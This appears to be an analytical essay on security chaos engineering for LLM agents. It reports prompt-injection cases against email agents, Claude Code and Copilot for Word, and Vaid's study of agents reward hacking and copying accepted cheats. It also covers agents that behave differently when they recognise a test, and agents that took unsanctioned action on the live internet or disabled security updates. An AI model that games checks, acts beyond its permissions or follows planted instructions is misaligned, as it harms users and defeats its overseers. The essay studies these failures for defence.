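A virtual patch stops being useful once attackers find a way around it. Fastly's rule looked for particular patterns in incoming requests, and within days of releasing it the company had expanded it to detect attempts to bypass it. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, a later post on the PHP flaws, warns that releasing mitigations too early can also reveal a vulnerability to attackers before everyone has a fix. AI may make this worse, since a model that can do original security research can presumably also work out the flaw from the rule.

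Shortridge is Chief Product Officer at Fastly, which sells the firewall that applies these rules. The products Fastly announced in September 2026 include another preventive product, an AI Firewall that tries to block prompt injection (text from an outsider that an LLM treats as instructions) before it reaches the model. Two others are closer to limiting damage. One caps spending on AI models and switches to another supplier if one fails, and the other stops agents from making requests that a firm's systems don't support. Fastly also publishes advice on AI-driven attacks, in *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, so it now has a commercial interest in a threat that Shortridge played down in 2024.

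This interest doesn't make her advice wrong. It makes her 2024 passage more credible in one way, because she was arguing against the fear of AI attacks, which helps sell security products. The September quotation deserves less weight because it was meant to sell the products it described.

### LLMs as tools for security teams

Hanselman's summary leaves out Shortridge's reasons, so the best guide to where LLMs might fit is her earlier advice to automate routine work and have people handle surprises. LLMs aren't neatly suited to either kind of work. They can often make sense of an ambiguous message, which ordinary programs do badly, but they may give different answers to the same question.

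Much routine security work should therefore stay with simpler tools. To find applications exposed to React2Shell, Shortridge recommended searching a firm's code for the names of the affected packages. An ordinary search takes little computing power and gives the same answer every time. An LLM would be more useful after an alert like the one at UnitedHealth, which did not identify the server. An agent with access to the network records might find the server in minutes instead of hours, regaining some of the time defenders lose to faster attackers.

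Letting the agent act on its conclusion is riskier. If it disconnects the wrong server, it causes an outage, and an attacker who learns what makes it disconnect servers could cause outages deliberately. A cautious firm might let an agent isolate a single server for ten minutes but allow only a person to stop all payments. The firm could test this on a game day by injecting the same fault with and without the agent, then comparing response times and the number of healthy servers disconnected.

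AI also adds to defenders' work. Fastly, which sells a remedy, says that coding agents are creating new endpoints, the addresses at which software accepts requests, faster than firms can document or review them. The claim is plausible and, if true, would make the staff's mental model of their own system even less complete. Staff who leave every ordinary incident to an agent will also get less practice at handling the incidents that the agent gets wrong.

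## Applying the approach to systems built on language models

Shortridge does not appear to have published a chaos experiment on an LLM. She has made the general argument for security chaos engineering and, in Fastly's announcement, called for control over AI features while they run. Other people have done the experiments, and several of them cite Netflix as the example they followed.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) puts tool-using agents through simulated production failures and claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate them, although a smaller study, ChaosLLM, appeared in 2025. *MA-Mesh* (2026) interrupts agents mid-task and corrupts their prompts or the work they pass to one another. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injects faults into the messages between agents. These studies mostly test whether agents can finish their work after an accident, while Shortridge is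 at least as interested in attackers.

Government agencies have come close to Shortridge's position without running any experiments. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from allied countries, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

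### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, in which an LLM follows instructions in text from an outsider, can be simple. If a recruiter asks an LLM to score job applications, a candidate might hide a line in their CV telling it to approve them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent.

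A developer joins the instructions and the outside text into one prompt. The model then predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from everything in the prompt, and nothing inside the model reliably separates instructions from text it should only read. Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, where an attacker typed commands into a form meant for data. Programmers solved it by marking the data so that the database could never run it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks it's quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove the problem.

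Shortridge's premise that failure is inevitable fits prompt injection better than it fits many ordinary software flaws. A team can address memory errors by switching to a memory-safe language, but no available model is immune to prompt injection yet.

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who misleads the LLM can do anything its tools allow, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. For example, an LLM reading somebody's message should have no more access than that person has. Developers should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. If the remaining risk is intolerable, they should consider not using an LLM.

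He is wary of any product whose maker claims it stops prompt injection, and of filters that look for known malicious phrases, since an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly. An AI firewall like Fastly's may still be worth having if it reduces successful attacks, but the design has to be safe when the firewall misses an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, similarly says that choices about an agent's memory, tools and power to delegate can contain its vulnerabilities or amplify them.

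### An invented experiment on an email agent

A hypothetical company has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends replies. The security team believes that an email can never make the agent reveal another customer's data. To test this, the team sets up a copy of the system with fictitious customers and sends it emails containing planted instructions. The hypothesis is that the agent will not reveal another customer's data, that an alert will fire within a minute, and that the person on call will revoke the agent's access within ten minutes.

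Suppose the agent ignores the planted instructions in each of 100 runs. If its true failure rate were 3%, the team would still see this result about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 3%, or about 300 failures in 10,000 hostile messages.

The company also has a network block that stops the agent from contacting unfamiliar addresses, and the block misses 5% of attempts. If the two defences fail independently, the block cuts the 300 failures to 15. But a misled agent could put the data in its reply to the attacker, and the block allows replies because answering emails is the agent's job. If every failure happened this way, all 300 would get through.

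The team can't tell from the 100 clean runs whether the block works, because the model never failed and the block had nothing to stop. The team has to cause a failure itself, which it can do by replacing the LLM with a short script that tries to send a fictitious record by every route the agent's permissions allow.

Suppose the script's web connections fail but its email reply goes out. No alert fires, because the alert depends on the block. After a colleague tells the person on call about the leak, she shuts off the agent's email, but its key to the customer database works for another hour. The team has found three faults, none of them in the model. To fix them, the team could restrict each lookup to the customer who wrote the email, attach the alert to refused lookups, and revoke both kinds of access together, then run the experiment again.

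Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed prompt injection since 2022, reports a larger test on a real email agent. Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to extract a secret from his agent by email, and about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. By the same calculation, the success rate could still be as high as 0.05% if future attackers resemble those volunteers. Willison thinks the result reflects real progress in training models, but he still wouldn't deploy a system in which prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

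### The filter that blocked a clean-up

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a safety filter approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the mode against prompt injection, and none of the firm's 720 attempts, which covered only 72 scenarios, succeeded. If repeated attempts at the same scenario usually end the same way, the test provides little more evidence than 72 independent trials, which would not rule out a failure rate of about 4%.

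Less than three weeks after writing about that result, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way to compromise Claude Code in auto mode. In a few runs the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the filter, which had allowed the action that started the program, blocked the clean-up command.

Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the agent never followed planted instructions. The case therefore doesn't contradict the 720 failed attempts, but it does show that a good score against one kind of attack is weak evidence of how a system will do against another.

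Tests of the separate parts could easily miss this failure, because a filter that blocks suspicious commands and an agent that tries to remove malware might each do well in their own tests. An experiment in Shortridge's style would put a harmless stand-in for the malware on an isolated machine and test the hypothesis that the agent can stop it or, if the filter blocks the agent's commands, that a person receives an alert. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

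### When tools give wrong answers

Agents also fail without any attacker. Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, inserted a thin layer of code between an agent and its tools so that the tools would fail in chosen ways. The agent had five simple tasks, such as converting €150 into dollars and splitting a restaurant bill. Iannillo tried five faults on each task with three OpenAI models and repeated each combination three times, for 225 runs in all. Each fault therefore had 45 runs:

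| Fault in the tool | Correct answer | Wrong answer without warning | Timeout or error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled reply | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong reply | 20 | 24 | 1 |
| No reply | 15 | 2 | 28 |

A tool that never replied caused the most failures, but nearly all of them were timeouts, which an operator can see. Slightly wrong replies were more dangerous because they led to a confident wrong answer in 24 of 45 runs, more than the other four faults combined.

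In all 15 runs in the last row that produced correct answers, the agent worked out the answer without calling the broken tool, so the fault never reached it. A team that counted these runs as passes would overestimate how well its agent copes with a tool that hangs.

The models tested were older ones: GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3. When the tool's replies were slightly wrong, o3, the strongest model, gave a wrong answer without warning in 4 of 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 for the smallest. Newer models may do better still, at least on sums they can check themselves. They have no such advantage when a tool looks up a bank balance, because they can't work out the balance by reasoning. For important values, it is safer to compare the tool's reply with a second source.

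A fuller version, with alerts and staff on call, would also measure how long people took to notice the wrong answers.

### Cheating among teammates

An agent that passes every test alone may behave differently in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance.

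Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each piece accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

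Vaid rightly concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour, but part of the increase had a simpler cause, a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A firm could therefore have found much of the problem by testing one agent with the exact instructions it would have in use. It would still have missed the further increase, from 44% to 96% for the main model, when a single accepted cheat appeared in the record.

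Judged alone, an AI reviewer was nearly perfect, but rejecting cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. A warning from an honest agent helped a great deal when the cheat had no label (20% of agents still cheated), but much less when the check had accepted it (82%).

Restarting with a new agent may be an easy way to recover. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not far above the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. Vaid didn't test whether restarts stop cheating that is already spreading, so a team would have to test this itself.

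Vaid's method is close to a chaos experiment, because most of its experiments plant one fault and compare the group's behaviour with and without it. The numbers shouldn't be applied to other systems, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and the models differed enormously. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Agents that recognise a test

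A firewall treats a test connection like any other, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that LLM agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but does something harmful in 10% of all other cases. Its failure rate would be 2% in testing and 10% in use.

Chaos experiments have some advantage here because they can disturb a real system during its ordinary work. But the precautions that make an experiment safe, such as fictitious customers and harmless files, may also let the model recognise the test. Experiments on containment avoid this problem. When the team in the email example replaces the LLM with a script, the result doesn't depend on whether a model recognises the test. Such an experiment can measure how far a failure would spread, but not how often the model will fail.

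The opposite mistake is also possible, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute suggests. In July 2026 the Institute ran 122 attempts at two simulated hacking challenges, and Willison recounts that it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. Some targeted real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their developers' safety filters. It knows of no harm, and it isn't sure how far the model involved realised that its targets were real. Anyone who experiments on agents needs to limit the blast radius with controls outside the agent, such as a network rule, because an instruction to stay within the exercise may not be enough.

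### Agents that adapt

Shortridge's premise that people are the main source of adaptation looks weaker now that software can improvise. *Agency is the New Resilience*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, argues that agents' behaviour varies because their surroundings do. If a file has moved, an agent can search for it. If a service rejects a request because the required format has changed, the agent can read the error message and rewrite the request. Older software could retry or switch to a backup, but only in ways a programmer had foreseen.

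Iannillo provides some support for this, reporting that agents with an unreachable tool still answered correctly in 31 of 45 runs, usually by finding another way. Fastly's *An Indispensable Pillar of Resilience* takes the older view and calls the human operator "the ultimate pillar of resilience". For routine breakdowns, GitHub Next's position is more convincing.

An agent may work around a safeguard in the same way that it works around a fault. Vaid's cheating agents met an obstacle and found another way to pass the check. The Australian guidance describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. GitHub Next says agents should act within guardrails, but somebody has to decide where those belong and notice when they no longer fit. People also have to choose what to sacrifice in an emergency, as when Shortridge's payment company shuts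 down its reports.

Successful workarounds can also interfere with learning. If an agent works around a broken service for six months without alerting anyone, nobody repairs the service, and the staff discover how much they depend on it when the workaround fails. A sensible design would record each workaround and report the ones that recur. Game days could include a run without the agent.

### Keeping people in control

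People may also be too slow to supervise an agent. If the hypothetical email agent answers 12 messages a minute and staff need ten minutes to revoke its access, it can send 120 bad replies before they stop it. A limit of 30 replies in any ten minutes would cut that to 30, even if staff responded no faster. However, the limit would also hold the agent to a quarter of its full speed on busy days.

Asking a person to approve every action is a poor alternative. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one of Claude Code's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the low refusal rate is plausible because people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. It also fits Shortridge's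 view that people are bad at repetitive tasks.

Under the Australian guidance, only actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse should need human approval, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. People would then see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. A team can test whether people read the requests by occasionally inserting one that should be refused but would do no harm if approved.

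### Harm that nobody can undo

An organisation can learn from a failure only if it survives the failure and can repair most of the damage. It can recover from an agent that deletes records if it has backups the agent can't delete, but backups don't help if the agent sends medical records to a stranger. Even the modest email agent can therefore do irreversible harm, which the company should prevent by never giving the agent access to records it doesn't need.

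Damage may also continue after staff switch an agent off. Willison describes a flaw that Håkon Måløy found in Microsoft's Copilot for Word, in which hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot copy them into the next document. Disabling Copilot would stop the copying, but somebody would still have to find all the affected documents before anyone used Copilot again.

This is a limit on learning by failure more than an objection to Shortridge, who also puts eliminating hazards first. For irreversible actions, teams should experiment only in simulation or with the dangerous tool disconnected, and should prevent the agent from taking those actions wherever they can. This applies whether or not a serious accident has happened yet. Willison predicted that 2026 would bring coding agents a security disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In late November, he listed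 it among his podcast topics as the disaster "that didn't happen". But the shuttle programme had completed 24 missions before Challenger was lost, and 24 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 12%.
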